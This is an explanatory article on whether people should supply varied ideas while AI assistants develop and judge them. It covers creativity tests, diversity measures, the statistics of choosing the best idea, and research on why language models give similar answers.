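# Dividing Creative and Evaluative Work Between Humans and AI Assistants

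## The proposal and the terms it uses

Dividing creative and evaluative work between humans and AI assistants means deciding who should come up with ideas and who should develop them, check them and pick the best. The question has become practical because assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can now attempt every part of a creative task, and because they tend to give similar ideas to everyone who asks.

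Suppose a kitchen goods company wants a new product, and a hundred employees give the same request to the same AI assistant. Each gets a practical, clearly described idea, perhaps better than the employee would have written alone. But thirty of the ideas are lunchboxes that track freshness, twenty-five are containers that stack, and most of the rest are variations on a few other products. The problem is that the ideas are too similar, which no employee could have seen from their own idea alone.

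One proposal for avoiding this is that people supply varied ideas and the AI develops, checks and evaluates them. This reverses a familiar arrangement, in which the assistant suggests and a person chooses. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, describe early AI writing systems as working that way, with the model offering ideas, suggestions or text and a human keeping responsibility for the piece.

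Versions of the proposal divide the work differently. *From Answer Givers to Design Mentors* (2026), which concerns AI feedback for designers, brings in the AI after an "initial divergent exploration" to support evaluation and refinement. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which concerns product ideas, has people identify the problems worth solving, define the space to search and judge how diverse the results are, while the AI quickly generates solutions within that space. Both versions have people start the work, but they differ on who should produce the solutions and how much of the judging the AI should do, which a slogan such as "leave the creative part to people" does not specify.

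### Divergent and convergent thinking

The vocabulary comes from the American psychologist J. P. Guilford, who tried to map the human intellect as a set of separable abilities. *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966* (Guilford and Hoepfner, 1966) classifies each ability by the operation the mind performs, the kind of material it works on (words, figures and so on) and the form of the result. It lists five operations. Two of them are cognition, which is recognizing information, and memory, which is retaining it. The other three bear directly on the proposed division.

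Divergent production generates new information from given information, with the emphasis on "variety and quantity of output from the same source". In one of Guilford's tests, people are given four initial letters and write as many different four-word sentences as they can using words that begin with those letters. Convergent production also generates information, but it aims for a unique answer or the one conventionally accepted as best. The given information may fully determine that answer. In one test, people give the steps of planting a new lawn in the right order. Evaluation means deciding whether something meets a criterion such as correctness or suitability, as when a person judges which of several conclusions a sentence fully supports.

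Guilford treated convergent production and evaluation as separate operations. The proposed division assigns both to the AI, so convergent thinking is used here in a broader sense to mean narrowing down to one correct or best answer, which includes checking, refining and selecting. Divergent thinking means producing many different possible answers to an open question. Guilford's distinction still matters because a system that is good at solving puzzles with one answer may not be good at judging someone else's unusual idea.

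Guilford, too, was arguing by 1967 that creative thinking involves more than divergent production, as *Problems in the Assessment of Creativity* (2024) notes. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives psychology's standard definition of creativity as the ability to make products that are both original and effective. Wearing a brick as a hat is original but not effective, and somebody has to do the convergent work of noticing that.

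In practice the two kinds of thinking alternate. An employee lists a dozen things that annoy people about leftovers and picks one, such as forgetting when the soup went into the fridge. The employee then lists possible solutions, such as a dial on the lid, a label that fades or a reminder on the phone, and chooses the dial. A colleague points out that the dial will not survive the dishwasher, so the employee looks for other solutions. Domanti and colleagues describe the creative process as an interplay between "inconclusiveness", when originality or effectiveness is still missing, and achievement, when both are present. Models of writing have a similar structure. Li and colleagues divide the work into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and their procedure repeats the last two steps once.

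This alternation complicates the proposed division. If the AI takes over everything after the first list of ideas, it also takes over the divergent thinking that comes up later, such as what to do about the dishwasher. A full version of the proposal has to specify whether people rejoin the work at those points.

### Two tests of divergent thinking

Much of the research on AI and creativity relies on two short tests. The older, the Alternate Uses Task, asks for unusual uses of a common object. In the version that Guilford and Hoepfner list, the tester names an object such as a newspaper, states its common use, and asks for up to six others. A related test asks for uses of a brick and of a wooden pencil.

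Researchers usually score the answers in four ways. Fluency is the number of ideas, flexibility is the number of different categories they fall into, elaboration is the amount of detail, and originality is how novel or uncommon the ideas are. The flexibility score depends on the counting rule. Guilford and Hoepfner scored the brick test by counting how often consecutive answers shifted from one class of use to another. *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, which asked people for uses of a pen, counted the categories. Someone who answers "wall, doorstop, barbecue, paperweight" for a brick switches between building and weighing things down three times, and so scores 3 under the first rule and 2 under the second.

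Originality is harder to measure. In the pen study, three raters scored every answer from 1 to 5, and a person's originality was the average across all their answers. Other researchers now train language models to imitate such raters. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, distinguish three traditions of scoring: human ratings, measures of the answer itself (such as how far its meaning lies from the object in the question), and measures of social rarity, which score an idea by how seldom it occurs in a reference group. The choice matters when many people use the same AI. If each answer goes to a new rater, "grind the brick into pigment" may get a 5 every time someone submits it, whereas its rarity score falls as more people submit it.

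The Divergent Association Task is quicker and needs no raters. Olson, Nahas and colleagues, in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, ask people for ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible in all their meanings and uses. People have four minutes, according to the British Psychological Society. A computer keeps the first seven valid words, so a misspelling or two does no harm, and looks up an embedding for each. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and similar texts have similar lists. The computer uses the embeddings to calculate semantic distance, a number for how far apart two texts are in meaning, which is smaller for "cat" and "dog" than for "cat" and "thimble". The score is the average distance across the 21 possible pairs of the seven words. The original test used embeddings from GloVe, while *Optimally sequencing semantic search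 predicts creativity* used Word2vec.

The task's *Frequently asked questions* page says that it measures "only a sliver" of creativity, and that a comprehensive measure would also look at whether responses are appropriate. The task cannot measure appropriateness because participants list unrelated words rather than solve a problem.

### Individual creativity and collective diversity

Both tests score one person at a time. If a hundred people wrote the same ten far-apart words, each would get an excellent score on the Divergent Association Task, but the group would have produced only ten different words. Individual creativity is how creative one output is judged to be on its own, while collective diversity is how much the outputs in a set differ from one another. The kitchen company had plenty of individual creativity but little collective diversity. Researchers use the term homogenization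 for outputs from different people or models becoming more similar.

The difference matters once people compare ideas, combine them or compete with them, but not to someone who wants a single idea for private use. Azad and Baten put this in economic terms by treating ideas as congestible resources, like roads. On this view, an idea loses value when many other people produce similar ones, even though the idea itself hasn't changed.

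A common measure of collective diversity starts from embeddings. The researcher computes an embedding for each output and then the cosine similarity of each pair, which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers when one treats them as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Diversity is then one minus the mean:

diversity = 1 − (sum of the cosine similarities of all pairs ÷ number of pairs)

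A set of *n* outputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so three ideas have three pairs and the company's hundred ideas have 4,950. Suppose three ideas have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The mean similarity is 0.8, so the diversity is 0.2. Three other ideas with pairwise similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 have a mean similarity of 0.4 and a diversity of 0.6.

Li and colleagues calculate the same measure for each story, as one minus its average similarity to the other stories written for the same prompt under the same conditions. Azad and Baten first rescale the cosine to run from 0 to 1, by adding one and halving the result. On their scale, the two sets above have diversities of 0.1 and 0.3. Raw numbers from different studies are therefore not comparable, though the ratio between the two sets is three to one on both scales. Azad and Baten use such a ratio when they divide the diversity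 of a model's outputs by that of human outputs for the same task. They do this because people also repeat one another, and more so on narrow tasks, so low diversity alone does not show that AI is the cause.

Rewording can raise the score even when the idea stays the same. For example, "use the brick to hold a door open" and "wedge it under the gate on a windy day" have somewhat different embeddings but describe the same use. Li and colleagues warn that paraphrase could raise diversity in their own data without changing the story. One remedy is to group answers by underlying concept and count how often two answers fall in the same group. For stories, researchers can compare plot summaries instead of full texts. Azad and Baten use both methods as checks on the embedding score.

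The average also doesn't show how ideas group together. Suppose four answers contain only two ideas, each stated twice in identical words. If similarity is 1.0 between identical answers and 0.4 between different ones, the mean over all six pairs is 0.6 and the diversity is 0.4. Four separate ideas that all have a similarity of 0.6 to one another get the same diversity score. Moon, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots*, designed a measure to deal with this problem. It first groups answers into clusters, such as building things with a brick or weighing things down with one. It then scores each answer by how isolated it is from the dense clusters and how poorly it fits any single cluster. Breaking up a brick to make dye scores well for isolation, while stacking bricks for a game of "extreme Jenga" falls between the familiar clusters.

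The formula does not measure quality. A hundred employees typing at random would produce a very diverse set, so a diversity score means little until someone has also judged whether the ideas are good.

### The argument in six premises

The case for the proposed division can now be set out step by step.

1. Variety across people has value. A company or a scientific field does better with many different good ideas than with one good idea many times over.
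2. AI assistants give similar ideas. The similarity has to hold between users of one assistant, and it matters more if it also holds between rival assistants, since otherwise people could recover variety by spreading themselves across several products.
3. People who take ideas from AI become more alike in what they produce. The sameness of the assistants does not guarantee this, because a user can reject a suggestion or change it beyond recognition.
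4. The extra variety that people supply is useful. Moon and colleagues state the doubt plainly: human ideas might spread wider only because people have more bad ideas, which AI avoids.
5. AI evaluates reliably. An LLM judge, meaning a large language model used to score or rank ideas or texts, has to recognize a good idea when the idea is also an odd one. A judge with a taste for the familiar would throw out the variety that people had just put in.
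6. People keep their ability while working this way. If they lose the habit of thinking up ideas for themselves, or the knowledge that good ideas draw on, the supply of variety shrinks.

If all six hold, people should supply the varied ideas, and AI should develop, check and evaluate them.

The premises about the value of variety, the sameness of assistants and the effect on their users establish at most that there is a problem, not how to solve it. A developer could try to make the assistant itself more varied by forcing it to begin from different starting points, which *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* considers, or by having it answer in the character of many different personalities, as Azad and Baten do. The claim that human variety is useful therefore has to hold up against what a better-prompted AI can offer. Similarly, the claim about evaluation requires the AI to judge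 about as well as the people who would otherwise do the judging, or so much more cheaply that a small loss of accuracy is acceptable.

One part of the proposal can fail without invalidating the rest. If AI turned out to be a poor judge of short stories, for example, people could supply the ideas and do the judging, and the AI could still develop the ideas they chose. The premise about keeping one's ability differs because it concerns effects over time. An arrangement that works well for an afternoon could work badly over a career, and an hour-long experiment cannot show whether it would.

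## Why differences between people's ideas have value

A company that asks a hundred employees for product ideas will build only one or two of them, so the quality of the best idea is what matters, and most of the others could be terrible without doing much harm. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2009) say in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that most organizations seeking an innovation would prefer 20 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 21 merely good ones. Manufacturers would prefer 21 good production runs, because one superb run doesn't make up for 20 that have to be scrapped.

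### The best of many ideas

Girotra and colleagues trace the statistical view of this problem to a 2001 model by Dahan and Mendelson. In that model, thinking up ideas is like drawing numbers at random from a distribution of quality, and the company picks from the draws. A higher average and more draws help, and a wider spread usually does too. If every idea in one pool rates 5 out of 10, while half the ideas in another rate 9 and half rate 1, both pools average 5, but the best idea in the second rates 9.

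The correlation between ideas, or the extent to which they succeed or fail together, also matters. Suppose thirty employees propose lunchboxes that track freshness. If customers turn out not to care about freshness, all thirty ideas fail, and the company has gained little from having thirty instead of one.

The size of this effect has an exact formula if quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and every pair of ideas has the same correlation, between 0 and 1:

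expected best = mean + spread × √(1 − correlation) × m(n)

Here the spread is the standard deviation of quality, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four and 2.51 for a hundred. *A Formula for the Expected Value of the Maximum* notes that there is no general formula for m(n) unless n is small, so for larger n one has to compute it numerically.

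The result goes back to Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, who showed how to get the averages of ranked, equally correlated draws from the uncorrelated case. The reasoning is short. One can split each idea's quality into a part that it shares with all the others and a part of its own, as *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments* (2026) does for correlated test statistics. With a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the split is:

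quality of idea *i* = √correlation × Z₀ + √(1 − correlation) × Zᵢ

All the Z's are independent standard normal draws. Z₀ is the same for every idea, so it raises or lowers the whole batch without affecting which idea is best, and its average is zero. The benefit of picking the best idea therefore comes entirely from the individual parts, which are smaller when the correlation is high.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate what this can mean for AI assistance. Unaided ideas have mean 0, spread 1 and correlation 0. AI-assisted ideas are better on average but more alike, with mean 0.5, spread 0.8 and correlation 0.6. The last column shows what would happen if the assisted ideas kept their mean and spread but were uncorrelated.

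| Number of ideas | Best unaided idea | Best assisted idea | Best assisted idea, if uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.28 | 1.73 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.51 |

Assisted ideas do better in a pool of two, because their higher average outweighs the small benefit of choosing. The two kinds tie at about four ideas. In a pool of a hundred, unaided ideas are well ahead, and the best assisted idea is only about as good as the best of sixteen unaided ones. The last column shows that correlation between the assisted ideas causes nearly all of this disadvantage. Without it, they would stay ahead until the pool reached about a hundred.

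The formula uses the correlation between the qualities of ideas, whereas studies of homogenization usually measure how similar ideas are in meaning. The two are related, since two nearly identical lunchboxes will probably sell about equally well. But a lunchbox and a chopping board can be equally mediocre, so a similarity score computed from embeddings can't stand in for the correlation in the formula. Real ideas also form clusters, so the correlation isn't the same for every pair. The example therefore shows how variety could outweigh a higher average, but not how often it does.

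The formula also assumes that the company recognizes its best idea. Girotra and colleagues tested this with groups of four, whose members worked either together for the whole session or alone first and then together. Groups whose members started alone produced about three times as many ideas. Their ideas were better on average, and so were their five best. The researchers found no difference in spread, so their experiment supports generating more and better ideas rather than more varied ones. Both kinds of group judged their own ideas poorly. The correlation between a group's ranking and that of independent judges was below 0.2 at best.

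Judging this weak would reverse the result of the example. If the judge's scores correlate at *r* with true quality within a batch, and both follow normal distributions, the benefit of picking the top-scored idea is multiplied by *r*. When *r* is 0.2, the idea picked from a hundred unaided ones has an expected quality of 0.50, compared with 0.75 for the idea picked from the assisted ones. The unaided pool gives the better pick only when *r* is above about 0.4. Variety is therefore of little use to a company that can't tell good ideas from bad ones, and if everyone relies on the same judge, the selection step could remove the variety again.

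Some benefits of variety don't depend on picking the best idea straight away. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, points out that a diverse set of ideas gives teams more to combine and refine, and yields products that suit a wider range of customers. One of its examples is the messaging service Slack, which began as the internal communication tool of a video game that its makers abandoned.

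### Groups that solve a problem together

People also improve one another's solutions, and a well-known simulation suggests that variety helps there too. *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004) arranges 2,000 possible solutions in a circle and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checks the solutions that many places ahead and moves whenever it finds a higher value. When none of its steps leads to a higher value, the next solver continues from the same place. The group stops when no member can find a higher value.

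Over 50 trials, groups of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.53, while groups of the ten best individual performers reached 92.56. The best performers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places. Ten employees who all use the same assistant's approach to a problem may also get stuck in the same places, however good that approach is.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, which critics have attacked more successfully than the simulation. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, argues that the theorem is trivial once one corrects an error in it. The proof allows unlimited copies of each solver. With enough copies, the "best" group consists entirely of copies of one solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random group is large enough to include every kind of solver, and by assumption all of them together always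 succeed. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, removes the copies, among other changes, and finds that diversity is still important but ability outweighs it.

Thompson reproduced the simulation but attributed its result to randomness. Groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median random group. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reply that the measure is flawed. It treats a solver with steps 5, 6 and 9 as completely different from one with steps 9, 5 and 6, even though both have the same three steps. Groups that Grim and colleagues built to cover as many different steps as possible did better than the random ones.

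Grim and colleagues object to what "best" means in the simulation. Because the values are random, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the best performers are only the luckiest. They therefore made the problems smoother, so that neighboring solutions had similar values and a solver could make gradual progress. Skill now carried over between problems, and beyond a modest level of smoothness, groups of the best performers narrowly beat random groups (0.760 against 0.756 in one comparison). But diversity helped when there were many possible methods to try. When solvers could draw on steps of up to 24 places instead of 12, random groups regained the lead on some of these smoother problems.

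Reijula and Kuorikoski (2021), in *The diversity-ability trade-off in scientific problem solving*, consider the simulated task too impoverished to explore this trade-off. A simpler model by Geller and Misiurewicz, in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, allows a team to have both ability and diversity. One or more of twenty possible skills can work on a problem, and a skill's strength is the chance of making progress with it when it works. Suppose one pair of people have the same two skills at strength 0.5, and another pair have four different skills between them at strength 0.4. If only one of the twenty skills works on the problem, the pair with different skills has the better chance of progress, 8% against 7.5%. If all twenty work, the pair with the same skills does better, 94% against 87%.

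None of this shows that varied groups outperform able ones in general, and the evidence from real groups is mixed. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* notes that empirical studies have found both positive and negative effects of diversity. People who share methods also share blind spots, and that mechanism survives the criticism. Hong and Page limit their claim to differences in how people represent problems and try to solve them. Two employees from different countries who learned the same design method might add no variety in this sense.

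### Comparative advantage and correlation

A common economic argument for dividing work is comparative advantage, the principle that each party should specialize in the task for which it gives up the least of the other. Suppose a company has an AI that can write 60 ideas or check 120 in an hour, while a person can write 6 or check 4. The AI is faster at both, but it gives up two checks for each idea it writes, whereas a person gives up only two-thirds of a check. If ten people switch from checking to writing for an hour, they write 60 ideas and give up 40 checks. The AI can then stop writing for an hour and do 120 checks. The company has the same number of ideas and 80 more checks.

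Comparative advantage supports the proposed division only if the AI's time is scarce. If another hour of AI work costs almost nothing, the company can buy the extra checks without reassigning anyone. It will then compare an employee's wage with the price of getting the same ideas from the AI, and the AI will usually be cheaper than an employee who writes a tenth as fast. Comparative advantage shows how to divide limited labor, but it doesn't guarantee that a person's contribution is worth its cost.

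The argument also treats human and AI ideas as interchangeable. A stronger reason for asking people is that their ideas may be less correlated with the rest of the pool. Adding one more idea of the same kind to a pool of a hundred like the assisted ones in the table raises the expected value of the best idea by about 0.002. Adding one unaided human idea that is uncorrelated with the pool raises it by about 0.04, twenty times as much, even though such an idea is half a unit worse on average. If the hundred ideas all rest on the same mistaken guess about customers, the human idea may still be good.

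AI can make up for some of this by generating more ideas, since about two dozen more would raise the expected best as much as the one human idea. But each additional idea helps less. Matching the best of a hundred unaided human ideas would take more than ten thousand AI ideas, and somebody would have to judge them all. The human advantage in this example also depends on the AI's ideas remaining correlated. If developers could remove the correlation without lowering quality, a hundred AI ideas would do as well as a hundred human ones.

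### Who bears the loss of variety

People may not protect variety even if it is valuable, because each person gets the benefit of using AI while everyone shares the loss of variety. The economist Oliver Hauser compares this to a social dilemma in University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity*. His experiment with Anil Doshi found that AI-assisted stories were individually more creative but more alike. Writers who learn that readers rate their AI-assisted work more highly have a reason to use AI more, which may make stories even more similar.

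Suppose ten writers sell stories to the same readers, and each earns 10 if nobody uses AI. Using AI adds 3 to a writer's own earnings because the story is better. It also makes the stories more alike, which costs each of the ten writers 0.5, including the one who used it. These numbers are again invented. One writer's earnings then depend on what the other nine do:

| Other writers using AI | Earnings without AI | Earnings with AI |
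|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 8 |

A writer earns 2.5 more by using AI, whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each earns 8 instead of the 10 they would have earned if nobody had.

The dilemma arises because each writer who uses AI gains 3, but the loss of variety takes 5 from the group. With only five writers, the group would lose 2.5, and everyone would be better off using AI. Whether real writers face a dilemma therefore depends on how much they lose when variety falls. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar the stories were, but similarity alone doesn't show how much readers or other writers lose.

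The kitchen goods company has more reason than the ten writers to prevent the loss, because it owns all hundred ideas and bears the whole loss itself. It could require teams to submit their own options before they consult AI, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East suggests. Independent writers have no employer to set such a rule, but a publisher could pay more for stories that differ from the rest, so that writers bear more of the loss when their stories are alike. Some experiments have tried paying for originality.

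### Work in which variety has little value

Much office work doesn't involve choosing the best of many ideas. An employee who needs meeting minutes, an expense report or a standard reply to a customer wants one competent document. With only one document, m(1) in the formula is zero, so the expected quality is the mean, and neither spread nor correlation affects it. AI help is worth having if it raises that average. Similarity can also be useful, since a clerk can process a hundred invoices faster when they all have the same layout.

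Variety in answers also has little value when a question has only one right answer. If two accountants calculate different amounts for the same tax bill, at least one is wrong. Different methods can still help, because an accountant who calculates the total another way may catch the mistake. Hong and Page's simulated problems also had a best solution, and it helped that the solvers searched for it in different ways.

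*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarizes earlier research as finding that diversity matters more than individual ability when groups estimate a quantity, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out, but that ability tends to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. For creative problem solving, it is often unclear which matters more. These findings need not conflict with Geller and Misiurewicz's result that diversity helps most on hard problems, because in their model a problem is hard when few skills work on it. A problem can also be hard because it demands a great deal of one skill, and then a second person with a different skill is little help.

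A single project can include both kinds of work. A kitchenware company benefits from a hundred different ideas for its next product, but it needs only one accurate set of washing instructions.

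## Why AI assistants give similar answers

The argument's second premise is that AI assistants give similar ideas. One assistant may repeat ideas when many people ask it the same thing, and its ideas may also resemble those of assistants from rival companies.

### Repetition within one model and likeness across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for both problems. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 for their main experiments, including requests for a metaphor about time and a short description of a collection of iPhone cases. They tested more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times.

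Researchers measured repetition by averaging the cosine similarity between a model's 50 answers to the same request. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers paired at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, reached 0.81 and used several of the same phrases for the iPhone cases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

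These similarities are hard to interpret, because two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" will have similar embeddings even though the ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using answers from 43 of the original models. Among pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs were above 0.8. Same-request pairs in general exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. So the models do repeat ideas, but a similarity of 0.8 doesn't prove that two answers contain the same idea.

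Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The rest used many other images, such as a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. Time was one of the most uniform of the twelve topics they tried, so the models' metaphors are probably more varied in general.

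Another way around the problem is to ask for one-word answers, which can be compared without embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 such requests, including "Name a tree", usually eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the trees and hammer 95% of the tools. When models were asked simply to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Even the answers that differed from the most common one tended to match each other. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

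People also favor certain answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Parikh compared the models' answers with those from an older survey in which American undergraduates listed examples from 20 of the same categories. On average, the most common answer accounted for 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. The comparison is rough because the students were listing as many examples as they could. But *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) found that models covered less of the range of human answers than equally large samples of people did, and Wenger and Kenett found a similar gap on creativity tests.

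Longer texts may be an exception. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The average distance in meaning was almost identical for people (0.825) and models (0.824), but the human essays varied far more in style (0.348 against 0.089). This suggests that some of the sameness readers notice is in style. It doesn't show that the models had as many ideas as the people, because comparing essays across several topics could hide repetition within each topic.

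### How a model chooses its words

A language model writes by estimating a probability for every possible next token, which can be a word or part of a word, and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, so it learns which words usually follow which.

Training a model to predict text doesn't have to make it less varied than the text it learned from. If 60% of writers continued "Time is a" with "river", a perfect predictor would do so 60% of the time. However, a hundred people would draw on different experiences to finish the sentence, while a model starts from the same probabilities each time it gets the same request. Different companies also train on overlapping text, so their models can learn similar probabilities.

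A setting called temperature changes how much the model favors probable words. At temperature *T*, the rule is:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1/*T*)

The symbol ∝ means one then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The table applies the rule to invented probabilities for the word after "Time is a", including 1,000 unsuitable words with a probability of 0.001% each.

| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
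|---|---|---|---|
| river | 78.6% | 60.0% | 16.2% |
| thief | 19.6% | 30.0% | 11.4% |
| weaver | 1.8% | 9.0% | 6.3% |
| any unsuitable word | 0.0% | 1.0% | 66.1% |

A low temperature makes the model repeat "river" even more often. Raising the temperature is a crude way to get variety, because it makes the three good words more equally likely but also raises the probability of the many bad ones, which together become the most likely result.

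Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable words whose combined probability reaches a threshold. At temperature 1 and a threshold of 90%, only "river" and "thief" would remain in this example. Jiang and colleagues used these settings, so the sampling may have removed some unusual answers. Users can't always change such settings. When Parikh set the temperature to zero, 47 of the 105 models, including every Claude model, gave answers as varied as before.

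### How later training could narrow the answers

A base model, which can only predict text, makes a poor assistant. If asked to write a metaphor about time, it might add a second homework question instead of answering. Developers usually turn it into an assistant in three further stages, each of which could make its answers less varied.

In instruction tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. Before this tuning, the base model can continue a text in the voice of a poet, a teenager or a lawyer, but the examples teach it to answer in much the same voice every time. Many of the examples may also come from other AI models, and the new model would then learn their habits.

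In preference training, people or another model mark the better of two answers, and the model being trained learns to make the preferred answers more probable. If seven in ten raters prefer a polished metaphor about a river to a strange one about a glacier, the training can push the model toward river metaphors for everyone, including the three in ten who preferred the glacier.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, and a scoring system gives each a reward. The training then raises the probability of high-scoring answers. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In theory, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is:

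new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ *β*)

*β* is the strength of the penalty. If "river" starts out twice as likely as "thief" and both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at two to one, because training doesn't reward the rarer answer for being rare. But if "river" earns just 0.1 more reward and *β* is 0.05, the ratio rises to about fifteen to one, so a small difference in reward can nearly eliminate a good alternative.

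In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward for quality alone, and the average number of different answers it gave to a request fell by more than half.

### Tracing the likeness back to the base model

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the narrowing begins before any of these stages. They studied two families of models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, whose developers have published a copy from each stage. They gave every copy the 100 requests that Jiang and colleagues had used and collected 50 answers to each request.

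Similarity was already high after instruction tuning, averaging above 0.7 for most requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised it only slightly. The requests that produced the most uniform answers after one stage also tended to do so after the next. Schaeffer and colleagues found that different ideas often score as high as 0.7, so that score is weaker evidence that the answers were alike. But the small increase after instruction tuning still suggests that the later stages were not the main cause of the similarity in these models.

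Instruction tuning could have created the similarity or brought out something already in the base model. To find out, Fortier and colleagues instruction-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples, plus 30 metaphors to teach it the form "X is a Y". None of the 30 was about the five test topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each topic. One image was clearly the most common for four of the topics, with more variety for hope, even though the examples had not supplied those images.

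Next, the researchers added one metaphor per topic and retrained the model from scratch. When the added metaphor used the image that was already the most common, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%.

They also tried training the model on food metaphors it had never produced, such as one comparing time to a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon. The model did not adopt these metaphors. Even when asked for a metaphor about time in exactly the same words as in the training example, it answered with a river 48% of the time.

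The model did learn to use the implausible time metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it, still less than 1% of the training examples. Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a favorite but can't introduce one, which is too strong given this finding. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that a new image needs more repetition than a familiar one.

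The most direct evidence for their view comes from base models, which have had no further training. Fortier and colleagues asked three of them to complete the sentence "time is a" and similar sentences on the other topics. With a plain introduction, Llama's answers about time ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, 87% of its answers were "river". With the same words in front, "thief" made up 85% of OLMo 3's answers and 76% of Qwen3's. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Making a base model write like an assistant was enough to narrow its answers and produce some agreement between models from different developers.

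Parikh's one-word answers fit this account, with one exception. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the overall favorite among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after instruction tuning, then hardly changed. The base model had already given those favorites high probabilities. The exception was "serendipity," which the base model never gave when asked to pick a word. After instruction tuning, it was the most common answer, at 14%.

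Fortier and colleagues tested small changes to a small set of examples, on one kind of writing and one fairly small model. Commercial developers use far more examples, and their choices clearly matter. DeepSeek's v3.2 and v3-0324 descend from the same base model, but v3.2 is one of the least conventional models in Parikh's census and v3-0324 is much more typical. The favorite answers may come from the base model, but later training affects how strongly an assistant favors them.

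### Whether models are becoming more alike

Even if today's assistants are alike, competition could make them less so. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in similarity over time in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, which covers 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave the models an Alternate Uses Task with 10 objects, as well as Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests. They grouped the models into nine periods by release date and measured the semantic distance between answers from different providers in each period.

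On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the real user requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Some providers have many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per provider in each period, and the distance declined every time.

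The result depends on how the researchers measured it. Each model answered each request only once, so the study can't show the range of answers it would give to different people. For the Alternate Uses Task, the researchers also computed one embedding for each whole list of uses. The embeddings of two lists can be closer because newer models lay out their lists in the same way, or because longer lists include more of the obvious uses.

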